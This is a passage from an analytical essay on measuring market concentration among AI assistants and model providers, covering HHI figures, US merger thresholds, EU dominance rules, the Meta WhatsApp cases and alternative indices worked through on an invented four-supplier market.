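ChatGPT's share could therefore have fallen by a third without anyone leaving, or with many people leaving and even more newcomers joining. The HHI is the same in both cases, but ChatGPT's market power is different. If existing users stay whatever happens, OpenAI can show them more advertisements while it competes hard for people who have never used a chatbot, which it can't do if existing users leave easily.

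Some of the fall may come from people who added a second assistant. Suppose 100 people all use X, and 20 of them start using Y as well. X's share of users falls from 100% to 83% and the HHI from 10,000 to 7,222, although X has lost nobody. Kantrowitz reports that 20% of chatbot users were using at least two apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. This increase matters for competition even though it doesn't show that people have left ChatGPT. It is evidence that leaving has become easier, since someone who already uses Gemini can drop ChatGPT with little effort.

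An absolute fall in use is better evidence of lost customers than a falling share. In Similarweb's data, which Kantrowitz also cites, ChatGPT's web visits rose by 50% over the year, to 5.7 billion a month, while Gemini's rose from 268 million to 2 billion. An HHI for these two sites alone would have dropped from about 8,770 to 6,150, even though both were growing. But in November and December, ChatGPT's visits dipped from an October peak of more than 6 billion as Gemini's surged, and by January ChatGPT's had only partly recovered. Market growth can't explain that dip, though part of it may be seasonal.

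Shares of business use have changed even faster. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2025, 62% a year later and 23% in July 2026. Yet these firms' closed models processed nearly forty times as many tokens at the end of the period as at the start. In the last six months, their use almost tripled, while use of all other models grew about sixteenfold.

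Closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, and those of four American firms had 23% a year later. Taboga warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. Because the first covers every closed model, the 57-point difference doesn't measure how much share closed models lost. A fall in the four firms' combined share also doesn't guarantee a fall in the HHI. If a single rival had taken the other 77%, the HHI would have been above 6,000. Akimitsu's figure for July was about 1,150, which shows that many developers shared the 77%.

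A few heavy users can also change token shares substantially. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models rose from about 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 29% in June, but according to Constellation Research, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers was running one in production that month. Taboga cites a report that one start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

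### Competition or an early stage

We would expect frequent changes of leader, such as xAI's sudden rise in programming on OpenRouter, if suppliers competed hard and customers switched easily. We would also expect them in a young market where most customers are choosing for the first time.

The two readings lead to opposite policies. In its September 2026 guidelines on dominant firms, *Guidelines on the application of Article 102*, the European Commission describes "winner-takes-all" dynamics as increasingly common in the digital economy. In *When Are Internet Platforms "Winner Take All"?* (2026), the American antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp objects that the Commission offers no data for this, and argues that entry online is easy and market shares are less stable than offline.

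Hovenkamp cites the internet's more than 25 million active e-commerce sites, which is weak evidence because the sites sell different things, and counting them doesn't show whether any one market will end up with a single supplier. The better argument is that a single winner is likely mainly where rival products are much alike, as search engines were. AI models differ more than search engines did, at least on OpenRouter, where different developers lead in different kinds of work.

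The Commission sees market instability as a reason to act early. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants free access to WhatsApp. Swissinfo's *Antitrust Ue ordina a Meta aprire Whatsapp a chatbot IA concorrenti* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that this was a crucial moment, when small firms and newcomers could still challenge the large ones. Commissioner Teresa Ribera added that competition in fast-moving markets can suffer well before a final decision, according to Teleborsa's *UE impone a Meta di garantire accesso gratuito a WhatsApp* (2026).

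Slowing growth can help distinguish the two readings, because turnover should fade if it comes mainly from people choosing their first assistant but continue if it comes from competition for existing customers. Apptopia's Adam Blacker told Kantrowitz early in 2026 that the market was flattening, although most of the devices Apptopia measured never used a chatbot. Comscore's estimate that ChatGPT's share of prompts fell by another 20 points between January and June suggests that turnover had not faded by June. This is only one estimate, and newcomers may account for some of the change.

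Turnover among developers can also leave other parts of the supply chain unchanged. Taboga argues that open-weight models redistribute profits along the chain rather than eliminate them, because most users buy a working service, not weights. When Kimi K3 launched, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions for lack of capacity. A developer can nearly match the leaders' models and still be unable to take many of their customers.

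### American merger thresholds

In the United States, the HHI has its clearest legal effect in merger cases. The US Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, part of the guidelines it issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, sets out when the agencies presume that a merger is illegal. They do so if the merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either the resulting HHI is above 1,800 or the merged firm has more than 30% of the market.

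The 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court judgment on a bank merger in Philadelphia. The 1,800 threshold dates from the agencies' 1982 guidelines. Firms can rebut the presumption, but the further the merger exceeds the thresholds, the stronger the evidence they need.

After the change of administration in 2025, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the 2023 guidelines, including these rules, remained in effect. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the agencies' work in the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current. The EU is revising its merger guidelines, and Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the final version is due by the end of the year.

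Sensor Tower's user shares for May 2026 give an HHI of 3,064. That already meets the first test's concentration threshold, so the presumption would depend only on whether a merger raised the HHI by more than 100 points. ChatGPT, with 46.4% of users, would trigger the presumption by merging with any rival that had more than about 1.1%. Two assistants with 3.3% each could merge without triggering it, because the HHI would rise by only 22 points.

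Changing shares can reverse the result of these tests within a year. In Apptopia's data for January 2025, a merger of Gemini and Grok would have raised the HHI by 47 points and created a firm with 16.3% of users, which would have triggered neither test. A year later, the same merger would have added 763 points and created a firm with 40.3%, which would have triggered both. Over that year, the market's HHI fell by about 2,000 points. An authority that relied only on the thresholds could have approved a merger in January 2025 between two firms that were about to become ChatGPT's largest challengers in that market.

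The two tests can also give different results. On OpenRouter in July 2026, the HHI was about 1,150 and the largest provider had a 19% share. If that provider merged with one that had 15%, the HHI would rise to about 1,720, which is still below 1,800. But the merged firm would have 34%, so the agencies would presume harm under the second test.

### Dominance in the European Union

Article 102 of the EU treaty concerns the position of one firm, whatever the HHI of its market. A firm is dominant if it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. Dominance is legal, but a dominant firm must not shut out rivals except by competing on merit. The European Commission treats dominance as a yes-or-no question and market power as a matter of degree.

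A share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough evidence of dominance. Between 40% and 50%, the number and strength of rivals matter more. Below 40%, the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely. The law firm White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes this last rule as a "soft safe harbor" that was missing from the 2024 draft. A firm with less than 40% can still be dominant if customers depend on it or if its rivals face serious capacity limits. Moonshot's pause in subscriptions shows that such limits exist in AI.

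The guidelines also allow usage shares as evidence. The Commission uses whichever measure best reflects market power, which for free products may be the number of users or the intensity of use. The choice of measure could decide a case. In July 2026, Anthropic had 29.8% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, well below the 40% line, and 65.1% of the spending, well above 50%. ChatGPT had 46.4% of users in May and 56.6% of web visits in October. None of these are shares of a market that the Commission has defined.

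Shares also depend on the period measured, which for the Commission is normally a year. If ChatGPT's share of American app users had fallen steadily from 69.1% to 45.3% over a year, its average would have been 57%, although it ended below 50%. In fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, the Commission gives high shares less weight because they may be short-lived, but it still considers them reliable if they remain stable.

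When assessing dominance, the Commission considers shares alongside barriers that keep rivals out, such as customers' inertia, brand image, access to data and the ability to recruit talent. Where research is important, it may measure a firm's position by its research spending or patents, which are closer to measures of AI development than usage is. A firm can be dominant while temporarily losing money, so an AI developer's losses wouldn't rule out dominance.

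### Cases about AI assistants

European authorities have acted over access to AI assistants, but the dominance they allege is in messaging. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened an investigation in July 2025 after Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. In October, Meta introduced terms that would exclude rival chatbots from WhatsApp, and in December the AGCM imposed interim measures. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* explains that the alleged dominance was in consumer communications apps. The AGCM (2025) also referred to an "AI Chatbot services market", as the market where competitors would be harmed.

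The Italian case ended without a decision on its merits. As Teleborsa's *AGCM chiude istruttoria su Meta AI* (2026) reported, the European Commission extended its own case to Italy in April 2026, which removed the AGCM's power to apply EU law to the same conduct.

In its June order, the European Commission (2026) likewise concluded that Meta was, at first sight, dominant in communication apps in the European Economic Area. Meta had readmitted rival assistants in March for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. The order restored the earlier free access until the investigation ends.

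Meta AI had no more than 3.3% of AI assistant users in Sensor Tower's figures for May. Meta therefore adds almost nothing to the HHI, yet the Commission considers that it could do serious and irreparable damage to competition between assistants by closing WhatsApp to rival assistants. An index of assistant usage can't measure this power because it comes from a neighbouring market.

The French authority's 84% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a more direct use of AI usage shares, but only in an advisory opinion.

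### Three proposals from November 2026

In November 2026 the *Network Law Review* published a special issue on measuring competition in digital markets. In *Special Issue*, its editors, Schrepel and Auer (2026), observe that products change every few months and that today's market share "may say little about next year". Three contributors propose different ways to deal with this.

Thomas starts from the difficulty of measuring shares. Lawyers normally define a market, calculate each firm's share and then assess its power. Thomas argues that if the shares cannot be calculated, these three steps merge into a single analysis of competition that focuses on effects.

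For example, an authority could ask an API's customers what they would do if the price rose by 10%. If almost all of them would stay, the firm has power over its price, whether its share is 15% or 60%. If many would leave, their answers would also identify the firm's closest competitors, which is the main purpose of defining a market. Thomas therefore calls for more empirical research, especially surveys.

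Asking customers how they would react to a price rise comes closer to the definition of market power than counting shares does. But people are often poor at predicting their own reactions. A firm also can't survey its rivals' customers every month to find out whether it has become dominant, so the law would be harder to follow.

In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, Hovenkamp (2026) recommends still using shares to assess market power, but requiring a higher and more durable share than usual to establish a given amount of power, and looking for other evidence that links the share to power. This is because digital shares can change abruptly when products are free and switching and multi-homing are easy. Hovenkamp gives Grok and DeepSeek as examples of how vulnerable leading firms can be.

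On Apptopia's figures, ChatGPT would have difficulty meeting the durability condition, because its share fell 24 percentage points in a year. Hovenkamp's examples are less convincing, because the newcomers' positions may not be durable. Grok had a 15.2% share in Apptopia's US app data in January but at most 3.3% of users across Sensor Tower's 25 countries in May, although the two firms measure different populations.

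Profit margins may be more informative about market power in AI than in search or social media, if an authority can obtain the cost data. Hovenkamp also argues that margins are a poor guide to power in digital markets because serving one more customer costs almost nothing, but this fits AI badly because running a large model for another customer takes real computing power.

Hovenkamp and the Commission both give little weight to a brief lead, so they disagree less than their dispute over "winner takes all" suggests. The Commission accepts a lasting lead as evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances, while Hovenkamp would still want more evidence. If switching becomes harder as people build up chat histories and connect assistants to their other software, waiting for both a lasting lead and that further evidence could mean acting too late.

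In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026), of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes a dashboard to measure whether newcomers can challenge the leaders and whether the leaders can keep them out. It has six indices: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Their weights would differ between technologies and over time.

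A simple measure of market mobility is the amount of share that changes hands, which is half the sum of all gains and losses. In Apptopia's data for the year to January 2026, it is 24 points:

mobility = (23.8 + 10.4 + 13.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 24.0

The dashboard would show this alongside less reassuring figures, such as the 71% of the world's AI computing power that five companies owned at the end of 2025. Its main advantage over an HHI is that readers could see the conflict between these figures.

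The weights are hard to choose, and they can change the total considerably. Suppose an authority scores openness from 0 to 10 and gives AI 8 for mobility and 2 for access to inputs. The total is 6.2 if mobility has 70% of the weight, but 3.8 if it has 30%. Varying the weights over time may suit a changing technology, but it also lets an authority choose them after seeing the result. Publishing the six indices without combining them would avoid this, although someone would still have to judge which matters most in a given case.

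### The case for simple thresholds

A threshold lets firms work out in advance how an authority is likely to treat them. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, a comment on the draft 2023 merger guidelines, credits the 1982 American guidelines with making merger law known and predictable because officials applied the HHI limits strictly. The US Department of Justice also defends its presumption as "highly administrable". An authority could challenge far fewer mergers if it had to prove the effects of each one from scratch.

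Some evidence suggests that the thresholds identify the right cases. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) cites an overview of research linking concentration to the likelihood of harm. Susan Athey and David Lawrence, who helped write the 2023 guidelines, wrote the overview, so it isn't a neutral source. Nocke and Whinston's results support the 100-point rise much better than the 1,800 level.

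AI developers know how many customers leave them, where their revenue comes from and what their models cost to run, while outsiders mostly don't. A rebuttable presumption based on high shares is particularly useful here because it shifts the burden to the firms, which gives them a reason to produce this evidence. An authority can also require firms to hand over their records, so it can avoid many of the errors in Similarweb's or Apptopia's estimates.

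With better records, an authority would still have to choose which unit to use. *Two Bridges Too Far* praises the 1982 guidelines, and that praise depends on strict limits and on markets that different analysts could reproduce. To make AI markets reproducible, an authority would have to announce in advance which product, region, unit and period it would use. The EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users for stricter duties comes close to this, because it can be applied without knowing the market's total.

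When shares are hard to measure, the American agencies may also fall back on counting significant competitors, which works best when there is a clear gap between these and the smaller firms. Sensor Tower's user data and Comscore's prompt data both suggest three significant assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Apptopia's app data for January also suggest three, but with Grok in Claude's place. The count is steadier than the HHI, but an authority deciding whether Google could buy the third-largest assistant would still need to know which one that was.

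## Estimating concentration without performance data

Besides computing a single HHI, an analyst who has only usage shares and prices can split the market into parts, infer how much customers value each model, count similar suppliers as partly the same, or recalculate the index under several assumptions. Each method uses an assumption in place of the missing performance data. These methods estimate concentration in deployment, since computing power is a better guide to concentration in development.

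The methods are easier to compare on one invented market. Ash and Elm sell closed models they trained themselves. Birch and Cedar sell adapted versions of the same open-weight model.

| Supplier | Price per million tokens | Coding (% of all tokens) | Writing (% of all tokens) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $5.00 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Birch | $0.50 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Cedar | $0.50 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
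| Elm | $3.00 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The HHI is 2,650 by tokens, equivalent to about 3.8 equal firms, and 5,031 by spending.

### An index for each task or price level

Splitting the market by task gives an HHI of 4,375 for coding, where Ash has 62.5% of the tokens, and 3,194 for writing, where Birch leads with 41.7%. The average of the two, weighted by tokens, is 3,667, which is 1,017 points above the index for the whole market. An average of this kind can never be below the pooled index, because

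average HHI of the tasks − pooled HHI = sum of the variances of each supplier's share across tasks

and a variance cannot be negative. Ash accounts for 704 of the 1,017 points because its share differs most between the two tasks. If every supplier had the same share of both, splitting the market would change nothing.

A single task can still be less concentrated than the overall market. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%, which puts the HHI at about 4,100. For coding, ChatGPT had 39%, Claude 33% and Gemini 15%, which puts the HHI at about 2,840 to 3,000. The overall shares therefore understate Claude's position in coding, where it nearly matched ChatGPT.

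The method assumes that customers with one task can't turn to suppliers that mostly serve a different one. Usage data can't confirm this. Birch may have a small share of coding usage because its model writes bad code, or because few programmers have tried it.

The task labels also have to be accurate. Aubakirova and colleagues report that OpenRouter's task data come from about 0.25% of prompts, sent by users who agreed to share data in return for a discount. A classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, which for a long agent task may contain little more than standing instructions. Random labelling errors mix tasks together and pull their indices towards the pooled index. If a fifth of the tokens labelled as coding in the invented market were really writing, the measured HHI for coding would be about 3,460 instead of 4,375.

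Prices are easier to observe than tasks, but grouping models by price requires choosing cutoffs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens in the top tier, those between $0.50 and $5 in the middle, and the rest at the bottom. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists OpenRouter's June 2026 prices as exactly $5 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.50 for Mistral Large, so all three would fall in the middle tier. Fixed cutoffs also go out of date quickly, since *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that prices in the bottom tier halve every 1.1 years.

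In the invented market, a dividing line just below $3 gives an HHI of 5,556 for the expensive models and 5,041 for the cheap ones. A line just above $3 gives 10,000 and 3,571, because the expensive group then contains only Ash. An analyst should therefore try more than one line, preferably at natural gaps in that month's prices. Even then, a split by price can separate equally capable models, since open-weight models have sold for about a tenth of the price of closed ones with the same benchmark score.

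### Working back from shares to perceived quality

Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, proposed the method behind the earlier comparison of ChatGPT and Claude, which works backwards from shares to quality. Dividing that formula by λ, the variation in tastes, and writing α for 1/λ gives

quality gap = ln(sⱼ/sₖ) + α × (pⱼ − pₖ)

where the price coefficient α measures how strongly a dollar puts customers off.

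Ash and Birch have equal shares, so the logarithm is zero. Their prices are $5 and $0.50, which were also the input prices of GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large in June. If α is 0.2, the quality gap is 0.2 × 4.50, or 0.9, so Ash would attract about 2.5 (e^0.9) times as many customers as Birch at the same price. In dollars the gap is $4.50 whatever α is, because equal shares mean that Ash's extra quality exactly offsets its extra price.

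The pooled figure does not show the large difference between tasks. With the same α, Ash's quality is 2.5 higher than Birch's for coding and 0.7 lower for writing.

#### Finding the price coefficient

A single month's shares and prices aren't enough to estimate α. Comparing expensive models with cheap ones gives a biased estimate, as in the trend line of Aubakirova and colleagues. *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand* (Nevo, 2000) explains the usual remedy, which is to use price changes unrelated to quality, such as those caused by a seller's costs. This takes a lot of data. Nevo's work on breakfast cereal used 1,124 combinations of city and quarter.

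The method also requires an estimate of how much people could buy in total, so that buying nothing has a share too. For cereal, Nevo assumed one serving per person per day. Tokens have no obvious equivalent limit, since one programmer's agents can use more of them than an office of people asking questions. The size of the potential market cancels out when an analyst compares two models, but it affects estimates of how many customers would stop using AI if prices rose.

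Alternatively, researchers can ask people to choose between hypothetical products with randomly assigned prices. Zou did this with subscription plans that differed in price and in how they handled users' data. Adding $1 a month reduced the chance that people chose a plan by about one percentage point, which in a logit model implies an α of at least 0.04 for monthly prices. But people may choose differently when they have to pay, and a coefficient for monthly subscriptions can't be used for prices per million tokens.

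Profit margins offer a rough check. In a logit market, a firm that maximizes its current profit charges at least 1/α more than its cost. With α at 0.2, that markup is $5, or ten times Birch's price. Birch's cost would be negative unless α were more than 2. The quality gap would then exceed 9, and Ash would attract over 8,000 times as many customers as Birch at equal prices, which is implausible.

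The formula assumes that a one-dollar change in price has the same effect at every price. Nevo points out that this makes customers of cheap products seem less sensitive to a given percentage change in price. Using the logarithm of price avoids this. With a coefficient of 1.1 on log price, close to the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated between hosts, the gap between Ash and Birch is 2.5.

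The size of the gap in perceived quality could be almost anything, but its sign is more reliable. Ash costs more than each of its rivals and has at least as many users, so its perceived quality must be the highest for any positive α. Elm costs $2.50 more than Birch and has half the usage, so Birch has the higher perceived quality if α is below 0.28, and Elm does if α is above 0.28. An analyst can safely report that Ash ranks first, but not how Elm and Birch rank against each other.

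#### What "quality" contains

Even a perfect estimate of α would not separate capability from the other parts of perceived quality, such as brand and defaults, which can have a large effect.

Suppose two free assistants are identical, but one comes installed on every phone. If 60% of people never switch and the rest split evenly between the two, the installed assistant has 80% of users. The formula gives it a quality advantage of ln(80/20), or 1.39, all of which comes from being the default.

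The order in which models arrive matters too. Kim, Salemi and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026). Ten simulated users chose between AI systems to answer factual questions and adjusted their preferences according to whether the answers were right. In one run, Qwen3, the system with the best benchmark score, arrived halfway through. In another, Qwen3 was present from the start and DeepSeek V3.2 arrived late. Both runs had the same seven systems in the second half.

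| | Qwen3's share (%) | Kimi K2.5's share (%) | HHI | Implied quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in proportion to benchmark scores | 28.9 | 20.4 | about 1,800 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 arrives late | 36.0 | 29.4 | 2,430 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 present from the start | 57.8 | 15.8 | 3,789 | 1.30 |

The quality gap between Qwen3 and Kimi appears more than six times as large in one run as in the other, although neither system changed. With so few users, some of the difference may be due to chance. The simulation also had no brands, defaults or switching costs, so real shares could reflect capability less closely.

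Reputation has a similar effect on real users. In Zou's survey, 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% for Claude. But 59% of people who ranked both trusted Claude more. If both cost the same and α is 0.04, the survey's shares imply that the average user values ChatGPT at $53 a month more than Claude, although about two-thirds of ChatGPT's users pay nothing for it.

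The estimate also counts switching costs as quality. According to Taboga, closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025 and cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models. With α at 0.2, these figures imply a quality gap of 1.7, but Taboga attributes the closed models' position partly to switching costs.

Perceived quality is a reasonable measure of how strongly customers are attached to a product. It helps estimate how many would leave if the price rose, but not whether a rival's model could do the same work.

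### Counting similar suppliers as partly the same

An ordinary HHI treats any two suppliers as completely different. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, since six kinds of barnacle are less varied than six unrelated animals. In 2012 the mathematicians Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, proposed a family of measures that take similarity into account. The one that corresponds to the HHI is

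similarity-weighted index = Σ sᵢ × Zᵢⱼ × sⱼ

The sum covers every pair of suppliers, including each supplier paired with itself. Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of suppliers i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. If Zᵢⱼ is 0 for every pair of different suppliers, the formula gives the ordinary HHI.

Two equal firms have an HHI of 0.50. If their similarity is 0.8, the two cross terms add 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, which raises the index to 0.90, equivalent to 1.1 completely different firms. This index is also the average similarity of two tokens picked at random from the market's output.

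Merging two identical suppliers doesn't change the index, which helps when it is unclear whether to credit usage to an application or to the developer of its underlying model. In the earlier example of six applications built on three developers' models, the HHI was 2,450 by application and 4,600 by developer. Giving applications on the same model a similarity of 1 raises the application figure to 4,600, and a value between 0 and 1 allows for adapted models. In the market above, a similarity of 0.8 between Birch and Cedar raises the index from 2,650 to 3,850.

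#### Where the similarities come from

Without performance data, an analyst can use family trees to estimate similarity. Leinster and Cobbold did this for butterflies in a rainforest, treating species of the same genus as half alike. Based on shares alone, the canopy had about 3.7 effective species and the lower forest 3.2. Allowing for similarity reversed the order, with 2.4 in the canopy and 2.8 in the lower forest, because most of the canopy's butterflies belonged to one genus. They admit that the value of 0.5 was arbitrary, but argue that ignoring the family tree discards relevant information.

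Shared ancestry is a weaker guide to similarity for AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although different companies developed them. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model, so ten agents had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The similarity-weighted index gives the same effective number for ten firms with equal shares and a pairwise similarity of 0.68.

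The two studies used different questions and measures of error, so their correlations are not directly comparable. But both studies give little support for a rule that sets similarity at 1 within a model family and 0 between developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that developer and architecture are weak proxies for whether models fail independently.

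Measuring correlated errors requires performance data, because someone has to know the right answers to identify the errors. An analyst can compare the wording or meaning of models' answers without grading them, but two models may phrase things similarly and still make different mistakes.

Similarity also depends on how much agreement we expect by chance. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). If instead both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each independently gets 60% of the harder half right, they agree on 76%, only because the same questions are hard for both.

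Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that accounting for question difficulty greatly reduced the measured similarity of 72 language models and reversed it for some pairs. The result also depended on which models they included. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the similarity almost disappeared, because questions that all these models got wrong were simply treated as hard.

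Whether errors come from shared training or from hard cases matters more to someone deciding whether to fund a new developer than to a hospital that wants a backup model. A new developer's model might avoid errors that come from shared training but would probably still make errors on hard cases. For the hospital, a backup doesn't help if it fails on the same cases as the main model, whatever the cause.

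#### More dependence, more competition

A similarity-weighted index can be badly misleading about competition. When two models become more alike, customers can switch between them more easily, so neither seller can charge as much. But the index rises with similarity, as it would if the market were becoming less competitive.

The table shows this for two equal firms under logit demand, assuming that the variation in tastes, λ, falls steadily from $1 when the models have nothing in common to zero when they are identical.

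| Similarity | Similarity-weighted index | Markup over cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | $2.00 |
| 0.5 | 7,500 | $1.00 |
| 0.8 | 9,000 | $0.40 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $0.00 |

At the bottom of the table, the index is the same as for a monopoly, although neither firm can charge more than its cost. Hosts of open-weight models come close to this case. Demirer and colleagues found that some of these models had more than 20 hosts, and that competition between hosts often pushed prices down. Yet the index is 10,000 if all hosts of a model are counted as identical.

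The formula is easy to misread because it looks like the modified HHI for firms that own parts of each other, with Z in place of λⱼₖ. A λⱼₖ of 1 means that two firms act as one and no longer compete, whereas a Z of 1 means that they differ only in price and service.

The similarity-weighted index therefore suits questions about dependence, such as how much of the AI in use could fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studies one such case by simulating a job market in which employers screen applicants with the same or different models. If the models make the same mistakes, other employers are likely to reject an applicant whom one employer has wrongly rejected.

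Second choices are more useful than similarity for measuring competition. Zou asked people which assistant they would use for each task if their usual one were unavailable, and found that switching was concentrated in particular tasks. Researchers can use answers like these to estimate diversion ratios directly, without testing any models.

### Reporting a range

When nobody knows how comparable the suppliers are, the honest result is a range. If every pair of different suppliers has the same similarity z, the similarity-weighted index simplifies to

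index = HHI + z × (1 − HHI)

with the HHI as a fraction. For the AI assistants in Sensor Tower's data for May 2026, with an HHI of 3,064, the index is about 4,450 if z is 0.2 and 8,610 if z is 0.8. If z could be anything from 0 to 1, the range runs from 3,064 to 10,000, which is too wide to be of much use. Applying the same z to two markets also never changes which of them ranks as more concentrated. To learn anything new about the ranking, an analyst has to know which pairs are more alike than others.

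In the invented market, Birch and Cedar share a base model. Suppose the analyst can defend a similarity of 0.5 to 1 for them and 0 to 0.3 for every other pair. The index of dependence is then between 3,400 and 5,905.

The range for competition comes from varying the market's boundary instead. The HHI is 2,650 if all four suppliers compete for all work. It is 7,222 if expensive models for coding are a separate market, where Ash has 25 of the 30 points of usage and Elm has 5. The other splits, by task or by price with a line just below $3, give values in between. All of these values are above the American agencies' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, so the choice among these boundaries affects only whether the market is closer to four equal firms or to one.

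These ranges cover only the assumptions that the analyst varied. They are not confidence intervals, and their midpoints have no special meaning. If the data also leave out some suppliers, the analyst must recalculate the bounds for missing firms for each boundary and each set of similarities.

### What to publish with the index

Published indices often omit details that readers need to interpret them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the HHI fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, but does not state whether the shares are of tokens, spending or something else. The three datasets it describes contain prices and facts about models, but no usage quantities.

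The choice of unit alone can double the HHI, even for the same people on the same day. In Zou's survey, the HHI is about 4,100 when each person counts only towards their main assistant, and about 1,960 when each person counts towards every assistant they used in the past month and the totals are rescaled to 100%.

The HHI also depends on which population the survey represents. Zou weighted the answers to represent Americans who use AI. Weighting them to represent all American adults would have lowered ChatGPT's share from 58% to 52%, raised Gemini's from 25% to 31%, and reduced the HHI by about 410 points.

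An index based only on usage should come with at least six pieces of information.

| Item | What to state | For the invented market |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What the shares measure, and how repeat or multiple use counts | Tokens, input and output together |
| Market | Products, tasks, prices, customers and region | Coding and writing, at all prices, worldwide |
| Crediting rule | Whether use counts towards the developer, host or application, and how adapted models count | The firm that sells the model, with Birch and Cedar separate |
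| Coverage | Whose use the data include and what they miss | All paid use, but not suppliers' internal use |
| Date | The period, and any change of method within it | November 2026 |
| Bounds | The range from missing suppliers and from uncertain comparability | No missing suppliers; 2,650–7,222 for competition, 3,400–5,905 for dependence |

Analysts should also publish the shares, broken down by application and task where possible, so that readers who disagree with the crediting rule or the market's boundary can calculate their own index.
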